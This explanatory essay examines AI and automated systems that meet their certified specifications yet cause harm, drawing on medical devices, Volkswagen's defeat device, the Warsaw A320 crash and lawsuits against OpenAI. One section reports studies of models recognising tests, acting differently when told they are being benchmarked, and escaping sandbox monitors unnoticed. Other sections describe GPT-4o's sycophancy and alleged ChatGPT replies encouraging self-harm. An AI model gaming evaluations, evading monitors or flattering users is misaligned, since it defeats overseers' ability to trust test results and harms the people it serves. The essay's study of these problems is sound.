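# When an AI system meets its certified specification and still causes harm

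## What it means to meet a certified specification

Before a medical device, car or aircraft goes on sale, its maker normally has to show that it meets a specification, which is a written statement of what the product must do and under which conditions. Certification is a decision by a regulator, or a body it has authorised, that the product meets that specification. The same process now applies to products in which software makes decisions, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A known weakness is that a system can meet its specification in full and still injure someone if the specification omits a hazard, a condition or a group of people.

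In an invented example, a company builds a bedside monitor that estimates a patient's breathing rate from a small radar above the bed. Its specification requires 95 per cent of readings in a test on 200 adults to fall within two breaths a minute of a nurse's count. The test protocol excludes people with severe curvature of the spine, whose chests move unevenly, but the instructions for use cover all adult patients. The monitor passes, the regulator clears it, and a hospital installs it on a general ward. Months later, it shows 16 breaths a minute for a woman with a curved spine who is taking six, so no alarm sounds and nobody reaches her in time to prevent harm.

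Judging this case requires distinguishing between what the hospital wanted the monitor to do, what its specification required, and what it did. The hospital wanted a warning whenever a patient's breathing was failing. The specification required only a certain accuracy in a certain group of volunteers. At this patient's bed, the monitor worked as it had in the test, turning chest movement into a number by a method that works for most chests but not hers. It met a specification that fell short of what the hospital wanted. If a loose cable had produced the same wrong number, the monitor would have departed from its specification, and the inquiry would proceed differently.

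Outsiders often cannot tell who took part in such a test. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023. It found participants' demographic details for 31 devices (4.5 per cent) and a sample size for fewer than half. Makers may hold more data than they publish, so these figures measure disclosure and are weak evidence of how good the tests were. But with so little published, a hospital could rarely have spotted the gap in advance.

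### How intent and specification come apart

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) defines a specification as "a description of what a system should do". This is difficult to write when the intent is expressed in words that people have to interpret, as it often is in traffic law. A driver must take "reasonable care", for example, and a driving examiner applies a personal reading of the rules during the test. An engineer has to replace "reasonable care" with something measurable.

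Researchers at Mobileye, a driving technology company, expressed five rules for automated cars mathematically, for instance by defining a minimum safe distance between vehicles. Sogokon and colleagues report that critics objected that the rules aim to keep the car from being to blame for an accident, rather than to avoid accidents altogether. The criticism may be slightly unfair, since one of the rules requires the car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. Either way, the dispute is about what the rules should require, so testing whether the car meets them could not settle it.

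*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between what people intend and what they specify the "semantic gap". One of its cases is AI Clinician, which advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in intensive care. Doctors want to cure the patient, and the developers had to express that goal as a score. The system uses 48 recorded variables to place each patient in one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs that should move the patient towards a higher-scoring state. A doctor also draws on the patient's history and a physical examination. Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so even with no fault in the software, the system may suggest more fluid for a patient who any clinician at the bedside could tell is already "waterlogged".

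The car industry distinguishes functional safety, which deals with hardware and software failures, from nominal safety, which deals with the decisions a vehicle makes when everything is working. Harm from a compliant system is usually a failure of nominal safety. A maker can follow ISO 26262, the international functional-safety standard for road vehicles, without addressing nominal safety because, as Burton and colleagues point out, the standard covers only hazards that arise from malfunction.

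### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that a system which meets its specification is safe and useful in practice. In *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, an FDA training talk for device makers, Tartal explains the difference with a hypothetical device that a first responder has to carry.

The designers of a device for responders define "portable" as weighing three pounds, plus or minus one pound. They verify that the device meets this requirement by weighing it on a calibrated scale. A review team then notices that responders carry other equipment too, and that some of them work at sea. After consulting a coast guard health technician, the team adds a requirement that the device fit into a standard emergency bag. A device could meet the weight requirement and still not fit in the bag. For validation,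 coast guard personnel carry production units in their own bags and report on the weight and on whether the device is there when they need it. Tartal sums up verification as "I made the product correctly" and validation as "I made the correct product".

US rules require makers of moderate-risk and high-risk medical devices to do both verification and validation, and makers often fall short on validation. In the talk *Design Controls*, FDA investigator Vernon (2020) counted 51 inspection findings on design validation in the 2019 fiscal year, against 37 on verification. In the most common validation failing, which concerned user needs and intended uses, makers had not properly understood who would use the device or where. Vernon advised that the users in a validation study should roughly match the intended users. If the makers of the invented monitor had applied the same idea to patients, they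 would have had to include people with curved spines in the study or state in the instructions that the monitor was not for them.

Under the rule that Vernon described, validation meant establishing that a device's specifications conform with user needs and intended uses. The FDA replaced that rule on 2 February 2026 with one based on an international standard, ISO 13485, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* page. Tartal now describes validation as confirming that the device can meet the requirements for its intended use. The older wording is more useful here because it required the maker to question the specification itself.

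Certification leans towards verification, largely for practical reasons. An inspector needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. US law requires every federal vehicle safety standard to be stated "in objective terms". It takes much longer to find out whether a product is safe in all the places and for all the people it will affect, and doing so can itself be dangerous. The ideal test of AI Clinician would be to follow its advice and compare the patients with a control group, but as Burton and colleagues note, doctors may refuse to act on a recommendation they consider unwise. The developers instead estimated the value of the advice from records of what clinicians had done. They had to assume that clinicians base their decisions only on the patient's present recorded state, which leaves out much of how doctors work.

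### The routes to market

Makers bring products to market by several routes, and people use the word "certified" loosely for most of them.

Regulator approval is the most demanding form of certification. In the United States, it applies to high-risk medical devices, such as those that sustain life. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the agency must find enough valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended uses. This standard comes close to requiring validation.

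The maker of a low- to moderate-risk device can usually seek clearance through a process called 510(k), which requires showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with nothing to compare it to can take a route called De Novo. The lowest-risk devices generally go on sale without prior review, as FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains.

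In third-party assessment, an outside body recognised by the authorities makes the decision. The European Union calls these "notified bodies". Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a notified body must assess a high-risk biometric system if, for example, its maker has not fully applied the relevant EU standards. Notified bodies can also be involved where AI forms part of a product that other EU safety laws already cover. For the other areas on the Act's high-risk list, the maker alone assesses the system. The text on that page predates an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and none of these high-risk rules applies yet. They start in December 2027 for the listed areas and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

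Self-certification is the maker's own declaration that its product meets the standards, and it is how American cars reach the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, writes the standards but does not certify any vehicle. Under NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the manufacturer must use "reasonable care" in certifying its product. NHTSA (2020) describes the standards as the performance that a vehicle must attain "at a minimum".

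A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated operating conditions. It can support any of the other routes. Burton and colleagues write that the argument for an automated car should show that the driving function is safe in all conditions that meet the stated assumptions, and should justify the remaining risk. The value of a safety case depends on those assumptions and on whether someone independent reads it critically.

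"Certified" therefore covers very different amounts of scrutiny. It can mean that a regulator examined clinical evidence, that the product was compared with an older one, or that the manufacturer printed a label. For AI medical devices in the United States, it nearly always means the comparison. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 96.2 per cent were 510(k) clearances, 2.5 per cent went through De Novo and 1.3 per cent were full approvals. Alshahrani also cites earlier work by Muehlematter and colleagues, who traced the chain of comparisons for many AI devices back to devices with no AI.

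The FDA defends the comparative route, reporting that a 510(k) submission now averages more than 1,000 pages, that the more serious kinds of recall affect fewer than 2 per cent of 510(k) devices in a year, and that heavier review would delay useful devices and draw staff away from riskier ones. These are fair points, but a recall rate includes only the problems that somebody noticed. A monitor that misreads a small group of patients may go on doing so for years, and a newer monitor cleared by comparison with it can inherit the same omission.

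Clearance is also weak evidence that a device was tested on patients first, because the 510(k) process does not require prospective human testing, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505, no study for 218, and no information either way for 180. Recalls had affected 2.6 per cent of the devices with a study and 7.8 per cent of those without, but there were only 43 recalls in all. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices, the extra risk for those with missing information was uncertain enough that it could be zero.

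General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have even less to be certified against. Under the AI Act, a model that conforms to an official EU standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. According to the European Parliament briefing, as of October 2026 the European Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such a standard for these models. It points developers to a code of practice, which carries no such presumption.

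### Legal terms

Most claims for injury fall under tort, the law of civil wrongs, where the usual remedy is money. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes harm of a kind it should have foreseen. Under strict product liability, the injured person has to prove only that a defect in the product caused the damage, not that the company was careless. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a strict liability law quoted by Burton and colleagues, defines a product as defective if its safety is not "such as persons generally are entitled to expect". For the invented monitor, a negligence claim would depend on whether a careful company would have thought of patients with curved spines, and a strict liability claim would depend on whether people are entitled to expect a ward monitor to work on such patients.

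A manufacturing defect occurs when one unit or version departs from its intended design, as with the loose cable. A design defect affects every unit, including those that meet the specification. The radar method may be a design defect. Design claims tend to be harder to win in negligence because the injured person has to show what was wrong with the design and that the maker should have foreseen the risk when the product left its control.

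A recall is a formal correction or removal of a product already in use, and a software update can count as one. A product can be recalled without breaching any standard. Some vehicle equipment isn't covered by the federal standards, but if NHTSA or the maker finds a safety-related defect in it, the maker must still notify the owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge.

Under the US doctrine of preemption, federal law can displace state law. Most American injury claims arise under state law, so a federal rule or approval may end a claim before any court considers the defect. Preemption can thus work as a compliance shield, meaning any rule that bars or limits liability because the defendant met a standard or obtained an approval. English law gives no such general protection. A regulator's approval does not rule out a tort claim, although compliance can count as evidence in the maker's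 favour.

These disputes often involve a developer, which builds the system, and a deployer, which puts it to use. Here, the developer is the monitor company and the deployer is the hospital.

### The order of judgement

Someone judging a case like the monitor's can first ask whether the system met its specification, because a system that broke its specification needs a different remedy from one that met it. They can then decide whether to stop using the system before deciding who is to blame, because other patients may be under the same monitor now.

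1. Did the system comply? Find the specification that applied when the monitor went on sale, and check this unit and its software version against it.
2. What was missing? In this case, a group of patients whom the instructions covered and the test left out.
3. Should it be stopped? The company or the regulator might withdraw every monitor, or the hospital might keep using it only for patients on whom it works.
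4. How should the rule change? Adding people with curved spines to the test would close this gap. Requiring the test group to resemble the patients on a real ward might close others that nobody has found yet.
5. Who pays? The loss may fall on the company, the hospital or their insurers, or it may stay with the patient's family.
6. Should compliance protect the company? Protection gives firms a reason to follow the rules and lets them plan, but the people whom the rules overlooked may then go without compensation.

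## Establishing which specification applied and whether the system met it

The first step in judging a case is to find out what the system was supposed to do. Several documents may describe the same product, and they rarely match. In the bedside monitor case, each party could be right about the document it cites. The company will cite the accuracy test its product passed, the hospital may cite the purchase contract, and the patient's family may cite instructions that covered all adult patients.

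### A procedure for checking conformity

An investigator can work through four steps:

1. List every document that could count as the specification.
2. Find the version of each document that was in force when the maker released the system.
3. Identify the software version and settings that were running when the harm occurred.
4. Compare the records of what the system did with each document, one requirement at a time.

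For the monitor, the list might look like this:

| Document | Who writes it | What it might require |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | Legislature or regulator | Validation with people who resemble the intended users |
| Technical standard | Standards body | A minimum loudness for alarms |
| Approved intended use | The maker, with the regulator's agreement | Use on adult patients |
| Permit | A public authority | A limit on the power of the radar signal |
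| Contract | Buyer and seller | An alarm within 30 seconds for any patient on the ward |
| Internal policy | The developer | No release while a known error affects a group of patients |

The investigator should give a separate answer for each document, because the consequences of a breach differ. A regulator can act on a breach of a regulation, but usually only the hospital can sue on the contract. Violating an internal policy may not be illegal, though it can be strong evidence that the company knew of a danger.

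Dates matter because specifications change. For example, a monitor that went on sale in January 2026 had to meet the FDA's old design rule, not the one that replaced it in February. If the FDA later requires makers to test on people with curved spines, that would suggest that someone had noticed the gap, but it would not mean that the earlier monitor broke a rule. The investigator should also check whether a later software update needed new approval, because a newer specification may then apply.

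The software in use when the harm occurred may differ from the version that passed the test. In 2012, Knight Capital's trading system made unintended trades because one of its servers was still running old code. The problem is worse with AI models because a product name such as ChatGPT covers a long series of models. The company that deploys a model can also change its behaviour with standing instructions, filters or stored memories of earlier conversations. An investigator needs the model version, instructions, filters and memories that were in use at the time.

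The last step depends on the monitor's logs of the raw radar signal, the breathing rate the software calculated, the alarm settings and the results of the device's fault checks. An engineer can feed the recorded signal into a clean copy of the certified software. If the copy also shows 16 breaths a minute, the software did what its designers built it to do. If the copy shows six, something was wrong with this unit.

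One wrong reading does not show whether the monitor met its accuracy requirement, which allows 5 per cent of readings to be wrong. The requirement applies to a large set of readings, so the investigator has to collect readings from many patients. If the logs are missing, nobody knows whether the system complied, and the maker's own declaration cannot replace the missing evidence.

### When documents or readings conflict

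The monitor could pass the regulator's accuracy test and still breach the contract, because the contract required an alarm for any patient on the ward. Anyone who says the monitor complied therefore needs to say which document it complied with.

Conflict can also arise within one document. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt to turn German overtaking rules into mathematics. Under one rule, a driver who moves to the left lane to overtake must not leave any following road user "endangered". The researchers had to decide what "endangered" meant before they could check anything against the rule. The rule could mean that the driver behind should never have to brake, or only that they should never have to brake hard. A car that pulls out and makes the driver behind brake gently would breach the rule on the first reading but not on the second.

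A mathematical proof does not remove this choice. In another project that Sogokon and colleagues review, engineers checked the control system of an unmanned aircraft against Britain's *Rules of the Air*. The rules are about 15,000 words long, and the engineers translated only three short passages, including the duty of two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. They then tested a simplified mathematical model of the aircraft. The result holds only if the translation matches the rule's meaning and the model behaves like the real aircraft. The engineers could not translate some requirements, such as those that refer to a pilot of a certain skill.

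An investigator who finds a vague clause in the specification should record which reading the maker used, who chose it and when. A maker that settled on a reading before release and explained it to the regulator is in a better position than one that found a convenient reading after an accident, although a court may reject either reading.

### When a pass proves little

A test can mislead even if the maker ran it honestly. Including people with curved spines in the monitor's test might not have helped much. If 1 in 100 ward patients has such a spine, a random sample of 200 adults would contain about two. The monitor could misread both of them every time and still pass, because a 95 per cent requirement allows it to misread ten patients completely. Only a separate result for that group would reveal the problem.

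Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a test on *n* patients finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 200 patients, that is 1.5 per cent.

A maker can also design a product to meet its specification only during testing. In the United States, a car needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showing that it meets emission limits. The main test takes place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

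Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty.

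These cars breached their specification even though they met the numerical emission limits in the laboratory. US rules also forbid a "defeat device", roughly any part or software that weakens emission controls in normal driving, and require makers to disclose software that alters those controls. An investigator who had listed only the emission limits would have wrongly concluded that the cars complied.

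Germany's vehicle authority approved Volkswagen's repair, a software update that ran one pollution control at full strength only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. EU law allowed such a restriction if it was needed to protect the engine. In July 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this exception covered only immediate risks of damage serious enough to endanger someone driving the car, and could not excuse a restriction that applied for most of the year. Owners had therefore installed an update that the regulator considered lawful but that was hard to defend under the court's interpretation.

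### Tests that an AI model may recognise

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to detect the test, but an AI model may detect one without being designed to. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe "evaluation awareness" as models recognising that they are in a test and acting on it. They warn that a model's behaviour in the test could then fail to predict its behaviour in use.

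Souly and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release. They placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They found none. But when an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned in writing before acting, it mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1 per cent of cases, compared with 36.3 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

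The rate has since been much higher in at least one test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes trends in its pre-release testing. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

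The finding would weaken any certificate based on such a test. The model considered whether it was being tested in nearly every run, so testers had almost no runs without that suspicion for comparison and cannot tell from the results alone whether it affected the model's behavior. A certificate could fairly cover how the model behaves when it suspects a test, but the certifier would need other evidence to extend it to ordinary use.

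The figure does not mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and even a model that believes it may act as it would elsewhere. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an artificial setting from suspicion caused by the task itself. A model asked to do something unusual and high-stakes may wonder whether it is being tested, even in real use. A test that provokes the same suspicion as the real task could therefore still be a fair sample of the model's behaviour.

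Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what happened with Volkswagen. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

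*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found an effect in the more worrying direction. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent against 53). The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. The drop may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line hinted at the purpose of the test.

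How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Anthropic has instead tried looking inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity found signs in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. A certifier would most need to know whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, and by how much, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of either.

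Developers have sometimes concluded that they could no longer rely on their own tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including one designed to provoke blackmail. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in similar real situations.

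Testers can make a test more informative by running the same task with and without clues that it is a test, as peralice did, or by comparing test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. They can also make the test more realistic. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and request patterns of a real coding product, after which the models struggled to tell simulated routine work from real work. But the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than the real work did.

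After an incident, a log without alarms is weak evidence that an AI agent stayed within its limits. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do, a monitor checked only the model's actions and had no access to its written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's account, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out got past the restrictions without setting off an alarm, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This figure does not estimate how often the released product would escape, because the test used a version with its safeguards switched off and the figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused.

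### What stands in for a specification in general-purpose models

For a general-purpose model, an investigator usually has to work with documents the developer writes about its own products. These documents fall roughly into three types.

Behaviour documents describe how a model should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five central values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions, in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, application developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both.

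OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, so an investigator can find the one that applied on a given day. Testing whether the system met it is harder. Under the spec, minimising harm includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of the model's actions, which leaves as much to judgement as "reasonable care" does in traffic law. Worked examples could narrow the meaning, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

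The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. The document is closer to a design goal than to a product specification, and a departure from it does not by itself breach any law.

Safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. They govern the company's decisions more than the model's individual replies, so they are most useful for judging whether a release should have gone ahead. A voluntary framework can also become legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow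 it. The developer still writes most of the content, so it can reduce its risk of a breach by promising less.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes system cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. Each card covers particular models and gives the developer's findings, usually without a pass mark that an outsider set in advance. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader cannot tell from this rating whether the models passed or failed.

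Public statements about safety can matter in court even if no law required the company to make them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced in October 2026. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. In such a case, the court can compare the product with what its maker told the public.

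### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, endorsed poor ideas and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI voluntarily began withdrawing the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version.

The update had passed its release tests. OpenAI wrote in early May that its standard evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the sycophancy, since people often reward agreement.

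The Model Spec then in force included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but nobody had turned it into a test. The update therefore passed every formal test while breaching OpenAI's own written specification, and an investigator who looked only at the test results would have missed the breach. After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release.

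### Raine v. OpenAI

In the GPT-4o episode, the written rule was sound but the tests missed a departure from it, whereas the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that the written rules themselves were part of the danger. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

The allegations below come mainly from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. It claims, in both strict liability and negligence, that the product was defectively designed and lacked adequate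 warnings.

The lawyers base their case about the rules on three published documents. TIME quotes the oldest, from July 2022. Futurism gives a fuller version of the second than the complaint does.

| Date | Instructions on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard; do not change or quit the conversation; do not encourage or enable self-harm; encourage users to seek support and provide crisis resources when applicable |
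| 12 February 2025 | According to the complaint, self-harm no longer appears under "disallowed content"; the model should take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent real-world harm |

The complaint argues that the 2024 instructions were contradictory because the model had to keep talking about self-harm and avoid reinforcing it. This seems overstated, since a volunteer on a crisis line does both, and the complaint's summary of the change omits the instructions to encourage support and provide crisis resources. But a volunteer can also alert someone else when talking is not enough. The quoted instructions don't make clear what the model should do if a user keeps returning to the subject for months.

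The lawyers' summary, *News Alert* (2025), describes the February 2025 change as downgrading the ban on encouraging self-harm. An investigator should check this description against the whole document, because a ban that has moved to another heading may still apply.

The plaintiffs also rely on timing. *News Alert* reports that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to 300 in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 per cent. The increase followed the February change, but that is weak evidence that the change caused it, because his condition may have been getting worse for other reasons. New wording in the Model Spec also doesn't affect a model until OpenAI trains or instructs the model to follow it, which can take time, as OpenAI acknowledged with its 2026 update. To test the claim, an investigator would need to know which version of GPT-4o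 Adam was using each month and what rules OpenAI had trained it on.

Whether the model complied with its rules is also open to dispute. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". If so, the system met a bad specification. But the 2024 document barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and some of the alleged replies would plainly breach that rule. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which would also suggest that the model departed from its rules. The difference matters for the remedy, because new rules would not fix a model that does not follow its existing ones. It may matter less for liability, since a weakness shared by every copy of the model could count as a design defect in either case.

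OpenAI first responded publicly in August, when, according to Fortune (2025), it said that its newer GPT-5 model had made progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance, and promised stronger safeguards for long conversations. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product. It cited terms of use that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or trying to get around its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of serious risk for years before he used it.

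The two sides rely on different documents. The plaintiffs measure the product against the Model Spec and the earlier, stricter rule. OpenAI measures the user's conduct against its terms of use, which work somewhat like a medical device's statement of intended use. The comparison is limited because no regulator approved the terms. OpenAI also presumably knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and that some users talked to it about suicide, since it had written instructions for such conversations.

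No court appears to have decided whether the Raines' allegations are true. The California courts have grouped many similar suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, and Bernard and Hendrix report that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco in October 2026. TIME reports that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That requirement fits their accusation of deliberate wrongdoing, but the strict liability claims do not depend on such proof. OpenAI says the complaint quotes Adam's conversations selectively, and it has given the court fuller transcripts under seal. Those transcripts and the training records for the versions of ChatGPT he used are the evidence most likely to show whether it followed its rules.

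## Finding what the specification left out

When a system met its specification and still injured someone, the investigator has to work out what the specification missed. Two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, developed a framework that helps to organise the search. Zave traces it to a 1992 paper on describing the world around a machine and a fuller one in 1997, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". The framework separates three kinds of statement, which for the bedside monitor might look like this:

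- R, the requirement, describes what people want to happen in the world. A nurse should hear an alarm within 30 seconds if any patient's breathing fails.
- S, the specification, describes what the machine must do. The monitor must turn chest movement into a breathing rate and sound an alarm if the rate falls below eight.
- W describes the world in which the machine works. Chests move in step with breathing, and a nurse is close enough to hear the alarm.

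*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) treats requirements as being about the environment rather than the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. So the monitor's programmers could do their job perfectly without ever seeing a ward.

The safety of the design rests on an argument that W and S together imply R, which logicians write as W, S ⊢ R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. If a compliant system causes harm, S was true, so the fault must lie in one of three places:

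1. W was false. The woman's chest did not move in step with her breathing.
2. R was incomplete. If the company had thought only about slow breathing, the monitor would stay silent for a patient taking 40 shallow breaths a minute.
3. W and S did not imply R. Suppose the monitor averages its readings over 20 seconds and sounds an alarm after two low averages in a row. That takes 40 seconds, which is too long, although every fact needed to spot the problem was known.

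Each fault needs a different remedy. If W is false, the system needs another sensor or a narrower group of patients. If R is incomplete, R needs a new requirement. If W and S don't imply R, the specification needs to be corrected. A proof that W and S imply R remains valid when W is false, but it no longer guarantees that the patient is protected.

W can never describe everything. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page based on the 1997 paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world "relevant to the software development project". Somebody has to decide what is relevant, and many gaps start with that decision.

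### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft had a valid certificate of airworthiness and was in working order, according to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

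Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 slows down with ground spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels, and with thrust reversers on its engines. Using either in flight could cause a crash, so a computer blocked them until its sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers would open if each main shock absorber carried at least 6,300 kg, or if both sets of main wheels were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). The reversers depended only on the shock absorbers.

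In Jackson and Zave's terms, R was that the pilots can use these systems whenever the aircraft is on the runway and never in the air. S was the sensor logic. W was the assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon puts weight on both landing gear legs or spins up its wheels.

The crew had heard reports of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, and approached faster than normal. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left shock absorber did not register the landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes began about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

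For those nine seconds, the computer met S and the pilots did not get R, because W was false. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated that at 149 knots the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes, which left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. The two shock absorbers needed 12.6 tonnes between them. The tyres were also sliding on a film of water, so the wheels did not spin up. Accepting either signal for the spoilers may have looked like a safeguard, but a fast landing on a flooded runway defeated both signals at once. (Leyman describes the logic slightly differently from the commission, but the two accounts agree on the delay.)

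The delay was not the only cause. The Main Commission put the accident down to the crew's decisions, and treated the braking logic and gaps in the operations manual as contributing factors. The crew had landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have climbed away and tried again. Leyman estimated how far the aircraft would have travelled if one factor at a time had been different:

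| Change | Distance from start of runway to stop |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| No delay in braking | 2,745 m |
| Less excess airspeed | 2,700 m |
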